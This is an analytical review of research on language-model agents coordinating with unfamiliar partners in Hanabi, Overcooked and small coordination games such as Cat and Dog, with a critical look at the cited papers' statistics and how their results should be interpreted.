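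Agashe and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are robust to unseen partners, because GPT-4-turbo scored at least as well with OBL-1 as with itself. This is weak evidence, since OBL-1 is a much better player and we would expect it to raise the score. Compared with the midpoint of the two partners' self-play scores, GPT-4-turbo scored 2.3 points lower with OBL-1 and 6.9 lower with OBL-4. SAD scored 11.0 and 15.9 points lower with the same partners, so the language model was still the better partner. Comparing each agent only with its own self-play score makes this advantage look larger.

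The midpoint may be too high a baseline here. If the weaker player largely determines a pair's score, GPT-4-turbo's own score of 13.66 is a fairer comparison. By that standard, the result with OBL-1 shows no loss, but the result with OBL-4 is still 1.7 points too low. Clashing conventions could explain this shortfall. OBL-4 reads more into hints than their literal content, and GPT-4-turbo may not have intended those extra meanings or recognised them in its partner's hints. OBL-1 takes hints literally, which makes it about the easiest unfamiliar partner for a language model.

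However, each average comes from only three games. GPT-4-turbo's score with OBL-1 has a standard error of 2.94, which is what three games with scores of 8, 17 and 20 would produce. The rise from 13.66 to 15.00 could therefore easily be due to chance. SAD's score with the same partner has an even larger standard error, 4.00. Both agents have much smaller errors with OBL-4, so GPT-4-turbo's 4-point lead there is more convincing, but it also depends on only six games in total.

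The paper's figures are also inconsistent. SAD's self-play score is 23.66 in the cross-play table, 22.00 in the text and 24.01 in another table. GPT-4-turbo's self-play score appears as both 13.66 and 13.33. These discrepancies don't affect the large drop for SAD, but they are a reason not to interpret differences of about a point.

This is cross-play between GPT-4-turbo and a trained program, not between two language models. The program's behaviour was already fixed, so only GPT-4-turbo could adapt.

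### What a text-reading trained agent adds

Unlike older Hanabi agents, language models have learned from a huge body of text and also receive the game itself as text. The effects of these two differences are hard to separate. R3D2, an agent built by Sudhakar and colleagues, helps because it receives the game as text but contains only a tiny language model and learns through ordinary self-play.

Earlier agents receive the state of the game as a long string of ones and zeros and choose from a fixed list of moves. R3D2 instead reads a short description of the situation and a phrase for each possible move, such as "reveal blue 2". It encodes the description and the phrase separately, then combines them to estimate how good the move is. Because it scores each move individually, the same network can handle the longer list of possible hints in larger teams.

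Sudhakar and colleagues trained R3D2 from three random seeds and played 1,000 games with each team. In two-player games, agents from different seeds scored about as well together as they did with their own copies. The comparison agent, trained by self-play on the usual string of bits, did much worse with agents from other seeds. Two R3D2 agents therefore did not need Other-Play or off-belief learning to play well together. In larger teams, R3D2's cross-play scores fell further below its self-play scores but stayed above 15 points. The researchers attribute the larger gap to having more unfamiliar players.

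They attribute this to the fact that equivalent situations look similar when described in text. If we swap red and blue throughout the deck, only a few words in the description change. In the older format, the same swap moves information to different positions in the string, so the network must learn separately that the two situations are equivalent. An agent that recognises the similarity should find it easier to treat all colours alike, and then has less reason to develop a special meaning for yellow. The effect would resemble that of Other-Play, and as with Other-Play, agents could still learn conflicting rules that apply to every colour.

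To find out how much the text contributed, the researchers also trained an agent that read the descriptions but chose from the usual fixed list of moves. It did better in cross-play than the agent without text but worse than R3D2, so text accounts for part of the improvement and the way R3D2 handles moves accounts for more. Starting from a pretrained language model made learning faster, but R3D2 played well only if training kept updating that model's weights.

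This suggests that text agents may be robust partly because of the form in which they receive the game, and not only because of theory of mind or general knowledge. But a text description isn't enough to make a model good at Hanabi. When Sudhakar and colleagues gave their descriptions to GPT-4 without training it on the game, it lost all three lives in every game, with an average of 3 points or less on the table. OpenAI's newer o3-mini averaged 12.0 points with a detailed strategy prompt and never ran out of lives.

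### The same model with different prompts

Softmax's *Hanabi*, an online league that had reached round 210 by September 2026, varies the prompt instead of the model. Each entrant submits a prompt containing the conventions they want their player to use, and four players form a team. Anthropic's Claude plays every seat except those run by one of two simple scripted programs. On each turn, Claude receives the entrant's prompt, the other players' hands, everything hints have established about its own hand, all previous moves and the legal moves.

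This is cross-play between scaffolds, which the experiment with Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini didn't test because both models used the same scaffold. If two entrants' prompts give the same hint different meanings, their players should misunderstand each other even though both are Claude. To measure how much this lowers scores, we would need each prompt's average score with copies of itself and with the other prompts. The public leaderboard shows competitive ratings, from 1,322 for the leader down to 792 for the seventh entry. Softmax advises readers to use average scores instead, because all four players in a game receive the same score and ratings can't distinguish two top players who always tie.

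We also can't tell from the league how Claude would play with a different company's model. The two studies that tested language models with unlike partners in the full game used models from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would play together. Newer models may keep better track of the cards and lose fewer points to bad notes. If so, they would have more chances to act on what they think a hint means, and disagreements about that meaning would be easier to see in their scores.

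## Overcooked kitchens with unfamiliar partners

Language models lost many points in Hanabi because they had poor memory for hidden cards. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have much less to remember. But a cook has to move at every time step, and language models answer slowly and read grids badly. Researchers therefore leave much of the work to ordinary code, which makes it harder to tell how much of a good score is due to the model.

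### What the scaffold does for the cook

Agashe and colleagues give the model a written description of the kitchen instead of a map. Before each decision, code lists what each cook is holding, how many onions are in each pot, what is on the counters, and how many steps each cook is from every useful place. If the partner is standing in the way, the code adds that to the description.

The model picks from a list of currently possible actions. Suppose Alice is holding an onion. One pot is six steps away but blocked by Bob, and another is seven steps away. The model can have her head for either pot, put the onion on a shared counter, wait or move aside. Code turns that choice into individual steps. The simulation can pause for each answer, but Agashe and colleagues consider their agents too slow for real-time play.

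Their prompt also tells the model that the cooks "have agreed to follow the following conventions". That is a fair description of two copies that receive the same prompt, but an unfamiliar partner has not agreed to any conventions.

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the code an even larger role. The model analyses the scene, infers what its partner intends and chooses a task, such as filling a dish with soup. If the task is impossible, the scaffold prompts the model to explain why and choose again. If the partner blocks the path, a route-finding program looks for another route. When the model has no clear goal, the code moves the cook at random, which helps to break deadlocks with trained partners. These last two behaviours are credited to the model, although the code produces them.

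In Cramped Room, ProAgent scored higher when its language model reasoned before choosing a task. It scored 204 with both an analysis and a guess about its partner, 184 with only the analysis, and 100 with neither.

### GPT-4-turbo with a human proxy

Agashe and colleagues first tested their models in self-play. GPT-4-turbo outscored two kinds of trained agent in three of the five standard layouts, but scored lower than both in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Weaker models struggled with the game itself, with GPT-3.5-turbo scoring 33 to 67 points, or about two to three soups.

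The researchers then paired GPT-4-turbo with a human proxy, a program that imitates human players. For comparison, they paired the same proxy with a second program of this kind and with an agent trained to play alongside such a program using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Where the table gives two scores, there is one for each starting side.

| Layout | GPT-4-turbo with itself | GPT-4-turbo with proxy | PPO agent with proxy | Imitation program with proxy |
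|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173.3 | 160 / 160 | 156.4 / 163.9 | 103.5 / 110.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260.0 | 180 / 200 | 72.6 / 178.8 | 136.5 / 137.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 160 / 140 | 126.4 / 129.8 | 59.0 / 70.0 |
| Forced Coordination | 180.0 | 120 / 80 | 58.9 / 76.9 | 20.5 / 31.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 160.0 | 140 / 100 | 69.5 / 57.6 | 38.0 / 44.0 |

GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the PPO agent in nine of the ten comparisons, although the PPO agent had trained with a similar partner. GPT-4-turbo compared less favourably with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, a training method designed for unfamiliar partners, which scored 300.3 and 217.1 in Asymmetric Advantages.

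We can also compare these results with the midpoint. The last column pairs two programs that imitate people, so it gives a rough estimate of the proxy's self-play score. Averaged over both sides, GPT-4-turbo and the proxy scored 150 in Coordination Ring, where the midpoint is about 102. They fell furthest below the midpoint in Asymmetric Advantages, by about 9 points, or less than half a soup.

The result in Forced Coordination is the most informative because neither cook can serve a soup alone there. The two imitation programs averaged about 26 points, while GPT-4-turbo and the proxy averaged 100.

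GPT-4-turbo played only one game from each side. Its scores of 120 and 80 in Forced Coordination represent six soups and four, so the difference between sides could easily be chance. On the side where it scored 80, it led the PPO agent's average by only 3.1 points, so delivering one fewer soup would have put it behind.

### Partners with habits of their own

Zhang and colleagues paired ProAgent with agents trained with five methods, some of them designed for playing with unfamiliar partners. They ran five games for each pairing and starting side, then averaged each agent's scores over its partners.

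As the first player, ProAgent had the highest average score in all five layouts. Its lead was clearest in Counter Circuit, where it averaged 126.3 points against 95.5 for the next best agent. It also did well as the second player, except in Forced Coordination, where it averaged 31.0 and four of the five trained methods scored higher. When paired with human proxies, it beat the trained agents in four of the five layouts.

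*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. The researchers ran ProAgent with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 in a version of Overcooked with more ingredients and jobs. They paired it with twelve trained agents that strongly preferred certain tasks, such as washing plates or fetching mushrooms. They also tested TALENTS and GAMMA, two trained agents designed to work with new partners, and their own language-model agent, BayesBeliefAgent. The table shows each agent's average results across three groups of partners.

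| Agent | Open kitchen | Ring kitchen | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent with GPT-4o | 556 | 248 | 3 |
| ProAgent with GPT-5.2 | 530 | 236 | 3 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-5.2 | 1,080 | 487 | 18 |
| TALENTS | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |
| GAMMA | 747 | 879 | 55 |

Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 hardly changed the scores, while the new scaffold roughly doubled them in the open and ring kitchens. Both trained agents still scored far higher in the ring kitchen. Goel and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the language model's planning, but since GPT-5.2 did no better, a stronger model may not be enough to close it.

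ProAgent's main weakness was choosing tasks that didn't fit with its partner's, even when it had correctly identified what the partner was doing. In the open kitchen, it identified the partner's current task 78% of the time, but in 41% of the decisions where its estimate was right, it chose or continued a task that didn't fit. For instance, a cook might detect that its partner has started washing plates and still keep heading to the sink to do the same job.

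BayesBeliefAgent uses a separate program to decide when the language model should think again. The program keeps a probability for each task the partner might be doing. After observing some moves, it updates the probability of task ψ by Bayes' rule:

new probability of ψ ∝ old probability of ψ × probability of the observed moves if the partner is doing ψ.

Suppose the program assigns a high probability to the partner fetching rice, but the partner walks to the sink. If that move is unlikely enough for someone fetching rice, the program interrupts the language model's current task and prompts it for a new plan, giving it the updated probabilities.

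In the open kitchen, this reduced the share of badly fitting choices from 41% to 20%, although the agent recognised its partner's task only one percentage point more often. With partners that preferred plating and washing, the average score was 1,190 when the probabilities were added to the prompt, 1,405 when they were used only to trigger interruptions, 1,533 with both features, and 1,080 with neither. Interruptions generally helped more than extra information in the prompt, but these scores varied a lot between games, and one group of partners in the ring kitchen did best with neither feature.

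When language models fail with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, they have often interpreted the partner's behavior well enough but kept following an outdated plan. These failures look quite different from a misread hint in Hanabi.

### Matched and mismatched depths of reasoning

Sometimes thinking about the partner makes cooperation worse. Two people who meet in a corridor may step aside to let each other pass, but still block each other if they choose the same side. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have similar trouble when they reason about each other to incompatible depths.

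A *depth-0* agent reacts to the current situation without predicting its partner's next move. A *depth-1* agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, predicts that partner's move and chooses the best reply. A *depth-2* agent assumes its partner is at depth 1. Two agents have matched depths when they are one level apart, because the deeper agent's assumption about its partner is then correct. Agents at the same depth are mismatched, as are agents at depths 0 and 2.

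The simplest game shows why. In each of 15 rounds, two players choose A or B. They score 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- Two depth-0 agents each see the other's A and switch to B. They collide again, switch back to A, and continue in step.
- Two depth-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A.
- If a depth-0 agent plays with a depth-1 agent, one switches and the other stays. They score, and neither has a reason to change afterwards.

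The researchers ran one version where players saw only their partner's last choice and another where they saw running totals of its past choices. They also used two grid games in which each agent had to reach its own goal without entering its partner's square. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to move away from its goal to let the other pass.

The fifth test used a symmetrical version of Cramped Room, where the cooks had to prepare and deliver onion soup. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, played every role, and each pairing played 30 times. The table gives the range of average results across pairings.

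| Game | Measure | Mismatched depths | Matched depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, last choice visible | Points out of 75 | 0 | 75 |
| A or B, totals visible | Points out of 75 | 0–22 | 75 |
| First grid | Steps needed, up to 30 | 23.4–30 | 5.9–6.1 |
| Narrow grid | Steps needed, up to 30 | 29.9–30 | 7.1–8.1 |
| Symmetrical kitchen | Steps needed, up to 100 | 83.5–100 | 43.8–51.0 |

Self-play between two agents at the same depth fails here, while pairing agents with different prompts can produce a perfect score. Trained Hanabi agents usually show the opposite pattern. The results differ because these games require the players to do different things, and copies that think alike tend to make the same choice.

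The effect is particularly strong because Mu and colleagues made the models' answers nearly deterministic and started the A-or-B games with both players making the same choice. In another test, they added a third option and made the answers more random. With only the last choice visible, mismatched pairs then averaged between 40.5 and 66 points, and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. A little randomness or an extra acceptable choice can help two similar agents out of a deadlock, but the test changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered more.

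### Estimating a partner's depth

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent. On each turn, it predicts what its partner would do at depths 0, 1 and 2, chooses one of those predictions and plays the best reply. It then checks all three predictions against the partner's actual move.

The researchers compared two rules for choosing between the predictions. *Follow-the-Leader* always picks the depth with the fewest wrong predictions so far. *Hedge* starts with equal weights, multiplies a depth's weight by about 0.37 each time its prediction is wrong, and picks a depth at random in proportion to the weights. If only the depth-0 prediction is correct on the first turn, Hedge picks depth 0 with 58% probability on the next turn and each of the others with 21%.

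The adaptive agent can infer its partner's depth from its moves when different depths predict different moves. In one kitchen game, the agent learned nothing about its partner's depth for four steps because neither cook was in the other's way. On the fifth step, both were heading for the pot. A depth-0 partner tried to take the same square as the agent, while a depth-1 partner waited. That one move was enough for the agent to yield to the depth-0 partner and go ahead of the depth-1 partner.

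With partners of fixed depth, both versions of the agent averaged at least 70 points out of 75 in the A-or-B games and finished the soup in 44 to 58 steps. But two copies of the Follow-the-Leader agent scored zero in the A-or-B games, probably because they kept adjusting to each other at the same time. Two Hedge agents averaged 68.2 and 64.3 points, since random choices let them stop adjusting simultaneously.

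The adaptive agent's advantage was smaller when the kitchen test included other kinds of agent. One was a simple planning program that Mu and colleagues call greedy. Another came from population-based training (PBT), where agents learn by playing with a group of others. In cross-play, the Follow-the-Leader agent needed 48.1 steps on average and the Hedge agent 49.2. The PBT agent needed 49.1, the greedy program 54.1, and the language-model agents with fixed depths between 56.0 and 64.6. The paper doesn't specify which partners each average includes. At best, adapting made the language model about as good as the PBT agent, with less variation between games.

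The adaptive agent usually classified the greedy and PBT partners as depth 0. They may still have taken the adaptive agent into account, because agents at depths 0 and 2 often make the same move. The depth estimate helps predict a partner's behaviour, but isn't a reliable account of how the partner reasons.

Mu and colleagues' agents used the same underlying language model with different prompts. In the experiments by Agashe, Zhang, Goel and their colleagues, the language model played with either a copy of itself or a program that wasn't a language model. None of these results show how two different language models, such as a Llama model and a GPT model, would play together.

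### Unfamiliar states rather than conflicting conventions

Language models often cope with partners that confuse trained agents. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the trained agents' failures to unfamiliar states, which is a good reason to doubt that language models cope because they are better at resolving conventions.

A small game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two numbered lights, one for each animal. Whether the number is odd or even shows Bob which animal Alice saw, so they don't need to agree on a button. However, an agent trained with a partner that always presses the same button sees only that button's two lights. When a new partner presses another button, the agent guesses badly, even though the light's number still identifies the animal. An agent trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random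 played perfectly with every partner.

To test whether this also happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in standard self-play and another ten with more varied starting situations. They let agents from the second group play each other and saved every tenth state of those games. They then trained each of these agents with its own copy, starting from randomly chosen saved states, and repeated the process ten times. The agents saw situations that other agents had created but never trained with those agents, so they couldn't develop shared conventions.

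With varied starts, the average cross-play score rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. In each kitchen, the gain was more than three-quarters of the gap between ordinary agents' self-play and cross-play scores. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, partly because self-play scores had also risen, and a gap of 44 remained in Counter Circuit. Conflicting strategies may explain some of the remaining gap. The saved states came from games between agents of the same kind, so they may not prepare an agent for a very different partner.

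Gessler and colleagues tested only trained agents, but their result changes how we should interpret the language models' success. When a partner leaves a plate on an unusual counter, a trained agent may face an arrangement it has never seen. A language model reads that the counter holds a plate, and its scaffold finds a route there, so the model can cooperate well without resolving any conflict between conventions.

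Agashe and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about situations in their games and compared four models' answers with their playing scores. Overcooked scores correlated strongly with understanding the kitchen, but only moderately with inferring the partner's intentions. Four models are too few for a precise correlation, but the pattern is what we would expect if the original game mostly tests practical understanding.

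In the symmetrical kitchen, two cooks can block each other even when both have full information and understand the situation. Only one of them has to yield, and they can work out which by watching each other's moves, without a shared code like the one that gives a Hanabi hint its extra meaning.

### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that cooks need a shared understanding of what their actions mean. Cooks see only the area around them, and each game has a randomly chosen recipe. In the new test kitchens, one cook can see the recipe and the other can't, so they have to communicate through their actions.

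There are three kinds of test kitchen. In *Grounded Coordination*, the informed cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, but this incurs a small penalty. *Test-Time Protocol Formation* has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can gradually work out a code. *Demo Cook* has neither the button nor this feedback, so the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

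The table gives results for the simpler version of each kitchen. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Kitchen | Ordinary agents, self-play | Ordinary agents, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Other-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 |

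Varied starts still help a lot in Demo Cook, where an ingredient in the pot is direct evidence of the recipe. In the other two kitchens, cross-play scores stay below zero even with varied starts. Recordings show self-play agents using private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, these agents sometimes stop moving or keep delivering the wrong soup.

These kitchens would be a much better test of whether language models can resolve conventions if the scaffold described only what each cook can see. The full description that Agashe and colleagues use would reveal the recipe to both cooks and remove the problem. Conversation could also remove it, because a cook who can name the recipe doesn't need to signal it using onions and counters. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) encourages language-model cooks to talk to each other and measures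 the process of collaboration as well as its outcome.

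## Small games that isolate one coordination problem

When a mixed pair scores badly in full Hanabi or Overcooked, it is hard to tell why. Hanabi tests memory, planning and signalling at once, and in Overcooked the scaffold handles much of the cook's task. Hayler and colleagues therefore tested language models in nine much smaller games, each built around one coordination problem. Some of the strongest models available still failed often, sometimes even when paired with themselves.

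### Two kinds of agent and three comparisons

The researchers used text agents, which choose moves one at a time, and code agents, which write a Python program for both roles in advance. They tested self-play, pairs of programs that the same model wrote separately, and pairs of different models or their programs.

Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote programs to play all nine games. Text agents cost more to run because they generate a new answer for every move, so only Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 played all nine games as text agents, and only in self-play. Text agents from different models played together in only three games: Cat and Dog, a reduced version of Hanabi, and a card game called Hint-Guess.

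### Cat and Dog

Hu and colleagues introduced the game Cat and Dog when they tested off-belief learning. A wall separates Alice from Bob, and Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side. She can end the game for 1 point, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or signal to Bob at no loss by turning a light on or leaving it off. Bob then names the animal or stops. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and stopping earns 0.5.

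If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and the pair scores 10 − 5 = 5. This works with any partner who understands the rules. If Alice signals with the light instead, the pair can score the full 10, but only if both players use the same code. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, so the players can't choose between them from the rules alone.

Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended. On average, signalling followed by a guess earns

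10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This beats the safe 5 from ending the game at once only when p exceeds 0.75. When p is 0.5, signalling earns nothing.

Two models need a strong shared preference to agree more than 75% of the time. If every model independently chooses "on means cat" with the same probability, two models agree that often only if the probability is above about 85% or below about 15%.

Bob needs much less confidence than Alice. By the time he sees the light, the safe 5 is no longer available, and guessing beats stopping whenever p exceeds 0.525. A weak hunch may therefore justify Bob's guess, but it doesn't justify Alice's signal.

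Hu and colleagues found that agents trained in self-play split into two groups. Pairs from the same group scored 10, and pairs from opposite groups scored −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning took the safe option of removing the wall and scored 5 with every partner. Agents trained with a method based on *cognitive hierarchies*, in which agents at each level learn to respond to agents at lower levels, skipped the safe option and used arbitrary codes. Adding levels of reasoning about a partner therefore doesn't necessarily lead to the safe choice.

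### How text agents use the light

When different text agents played Cat and Dog together, they generally scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the rule "on means cat". That worked when it played with itself, but other models had no particular reason to follow it.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that neither code had an inherent advantage and considered removing the wall, but it signalled anyway because turning something on usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "light on = dog" was the natural convention because a light is an active warning. Each model treated its own code as the obvious one, and the pair lost 10 points.

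Hayler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with newer versions of Grok and Gemini. Each cell below is the average of five games.

| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

As Alice, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 games, so it must have removed the wall every time. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on a private code instead, so a new version of a model can play the same game quite differently.

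The twelve mixed cells average 2.9 points, clearly less than the safe 5. The four self-play cells average 4.5, but with so few games, the difference between 4.5 and 2.9 could easily be due to chance. The table is good evidence that these models take bad risks, but not that they do worse with each other than with copies of themselves. A single cell is even weaker evidence, since an average of −1, for example, could come from three safe games and two wrong guesses.

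The self-play results are clearer because each model played 100 games. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points and scored below zero in 9% of games. These figures fit 74 games in which Alice removed the wall, 17 in which Bob guessed correctly from the light and 9 in which he guessed wrong. Bob would then have read the light correctly about 65% of the time, too rarely to make signalling worthwhile.

Grok 4.1 Fast, which averaged −0.75 in self-play, failed in 53% of games. Those figures fit 3 safe games, 44 correct guesses and 53 wrong ones, so Bob guessed no better than chance. When the researchers prompted Grok repeatedly from the same positions, they found that, as Alice, it turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob couldn't use the light to tell which animal it was.

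Perhaps a model that sees a cat decides that "on" should mean cat, while a separate copy that sees a dog decides "on" should mean dog. Each choice looks reasonable alone, but together they make the signal useless. A trained agent or a program avoids this because it has to specify what to do in both cases.

### The other small games

The nine games cover several kinds of coordination problem. In two of them, the players must take different roles. In *Narrow Tunnel*, two players must swap ends of a passage that has room for only one in the middle. Hayler and colleagues based it on a video of two Waymo robotaxis that each kept trying to let the other through. In *Brittle Bridge*, both players must cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for more than one turn in a row. The penalty for a collapse is 1,000 points. Both games also deduct a point every turn.

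*Ad-Hoc Conventions* is Cat and Dog played for ten rounds with coloured levers instead of animals. The players can learn from earlier rounds and settle on a code. A harder version scrambles the signals, so Alice presses a button without knowing which signal Bob will see.

In *Tiny Hanabi*, each of two players holds one of two cards. The first player can use their move to signal their card to the second, which can earn them up to 10 points, but a safe pair of moves always earns 8. The original game has one best code for signalling the card. Hayler and colleagues added a version with two equally good codes.

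In the last two games, the players must make matching choices. The *Matrix Game* has a grid with many equally good cells. In *Permuted Levers*, the players have ten rounds to match on one of five levers. The lever numbers are scrambled differently for each player, so they can't rely on both choosing number one.

The table gives self-play scores for text agents, with the share of games that counted as failures in brackets.

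| Game | Score for comparison | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 (safe) | −0.75 (53%) | 4.50 (9%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 (safe) | 95.8 (4%) | 82.7 (16%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 50 (safe) | 82.0 (8%) | 77.0 (14%) |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 (safe) | 7.38 (23%) | 8.92 (10%) |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 8 (safe) | 7.80 (21%) | 7.88 (20%) |
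| Brittle Bridge | −9 (best program) | −149.7 (14%) | −13.0 (10%) |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5 (best programs) | −5.6 (0%) | −8.9 (2%) |
| Matrix Game | 1 (maximum) | 0.62 (34%) | 0.78 (22%) |
| Permuted Levers | 10 (maximum) | 6.1 (2%) | 7.2 (2%) |

Hayler and colleagues report failure rates because averages can hide serious mistakes. In Tiny Hanabi, a pair that scores 10 in four games out of five and zero in the fifth averages 8, the same as a pair that always plays safe. In the version with two equal codes, both models came close to this mix of 10s and zeros.

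They conclude that both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games, all but Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. This count depends on a strict standard, because they expect a failure rate near zero in such simple games. Grok's 4% failure rate in Ad-Hoc Conventions therefore counts as high, although it failed only two of 50 games and its average score was almost twice the safe score.

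The definition of failure also varies between games. In Brittle Bridge, any score of −20 or lower counts as a failure. GPT-5.2 averaged −13, and a single collapse in its 50 games would have pulled that average below −20, so all of its failures must have been slow crossings. Grok's average suggests that the bridge collapsed in each of its seven failures. In Permuted Levers, a pair fails only if it never matches in ten rounds. A pair choosing at random would match at least once about 89% of the time, so the average of six or seven matches is more informative than the low failure rate.

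Both models did much better than the safe score in the two versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions, even with scrambled signals, so they don't fail at every coordination game. They seem able to build a code when they can see whether earlier guesses were right. But these were self-play games, so we don't know whether two different models would settle on a code as easily.

### Programs that agree only with themselves

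Two programs written by different models can't adapt to each other unless the models wrote that ability into them. The next table gives average scores for the five models' programs. The researchers collected six programs from each model for every game and played each pairing 100 times.

| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
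| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

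In Cat and Dog, programs from different models failed in 51% of games, about what we would expect if half of the pairs shared a code and half used opposite ones. Some programs listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which put "off" first and matched it with "cat".

Most of the loss in Cat and Dog already appears when two programs come from the same model, but the models differ a lot.

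| Model | One program | Two programs from this model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each had its own stable preference, and they did worst with other models' programs. The other three models were less consistent. Developers who tested Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 only with programs from the same model would see nearly perfect scores and miss the losses with other models' programs.

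The middle column uses only three pairs of programs per model, so Claude's −7.50 doesn't prove that it usually contradicts itself. The researchers also chose the setting that makes answers most repeatable, though most of the leading models' answers still vary. With more random answers, Gemini and GPT-5.2 might look less consistent.

Ad-Hoc Conventions shows how rigid programs can be. Programs from different models averaged 25.5 points over ten rounds, about half the safe score. Grok's typical program matched signals to levers in the order the prompt listed them, while Gemini's sorted both lists alphabetically, which gave the opposite code. DeepSeek revealed the first lever and then used its signals to mean "same as last time" or "changed". Many programs followed such a plan to the end, although a player could have noticed after a round or two that its partner's answers were wrong.

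In Narrow Tunnel, a Claude program made the player moving right give way, whereas a GPT-5.2 program gave that player priority. If Claude's program starts on the left and GPT-5.2's on the right, both wait. If they swap sides, both try to enter at once and block each other. The pair fails in both role assignments, so averaging over them would not help.

The gap between self-play and cross-play was small in the Matrix Game and in the version of Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, where most programs happened to use the same alphabetical code. In Brittle Bridge, cross-play scores were higher than self-play scores. In self-play, DeepSeek's programs averaged −598 and Claude's averaged −293, so many of them didn't work even when they controlled both players. Poor programming explains these results better than incompatible conventions do.

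Cross-play also beat self-play in Permuted Levers. Claude's programs matched only 2.3 times out of ten when paired with copies of themselves, little better than chance, but 9.2 times when paired with a different Claude program. Two players who follow identical rules may each switch to the other's last choice and miss again. Mu and colleagues saw the same problem between text agents with equal reasoning depths.

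### Hanabi with nine points and one life

Hayler and colleagues tested whether the same problems occur in a more complex game, a version of Hanabi reduced to three colours and three ranks. The deck has 18 cards, a perfect score is 9, and the team has three hint tokens and one life. Pairs of text agents from different models scored well below the 7.7 points that other researchers had reported for a trained agent.

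Most failures happened because the agents made different assumptions about which conventions they shared. A common failure involved the *Good Touch Principle*, a rule among experienced human players to hint only at cards the team will eventually play. If your partner follows this rule, every card they hint at is useful.

In one game, a yellow 1 had already been played. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which was useless, and a newly drawn red 1, which was playable. An earlier hint had identified the yellow card as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro then hinted at all the 1s, expecting GPT-5.2 to see that the hint gave new information only about the red card. GPT-5.2 assumed that its partner wouldn't point out useless cards, concluded that both were playable, and played the older one. The team lost its only life and scored zero.

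Gemini's hint makes sense if the players don't follow the Good Touch Principle, and GPT-5.2's interpretation makes sense if they do. Weak memory may also have contributed, because GPT-5.2 reasoned as though Gemini had just hinted at both cards for the first time. Even in this small game, a clash of conventions can be hard to distinguish from weak memory.

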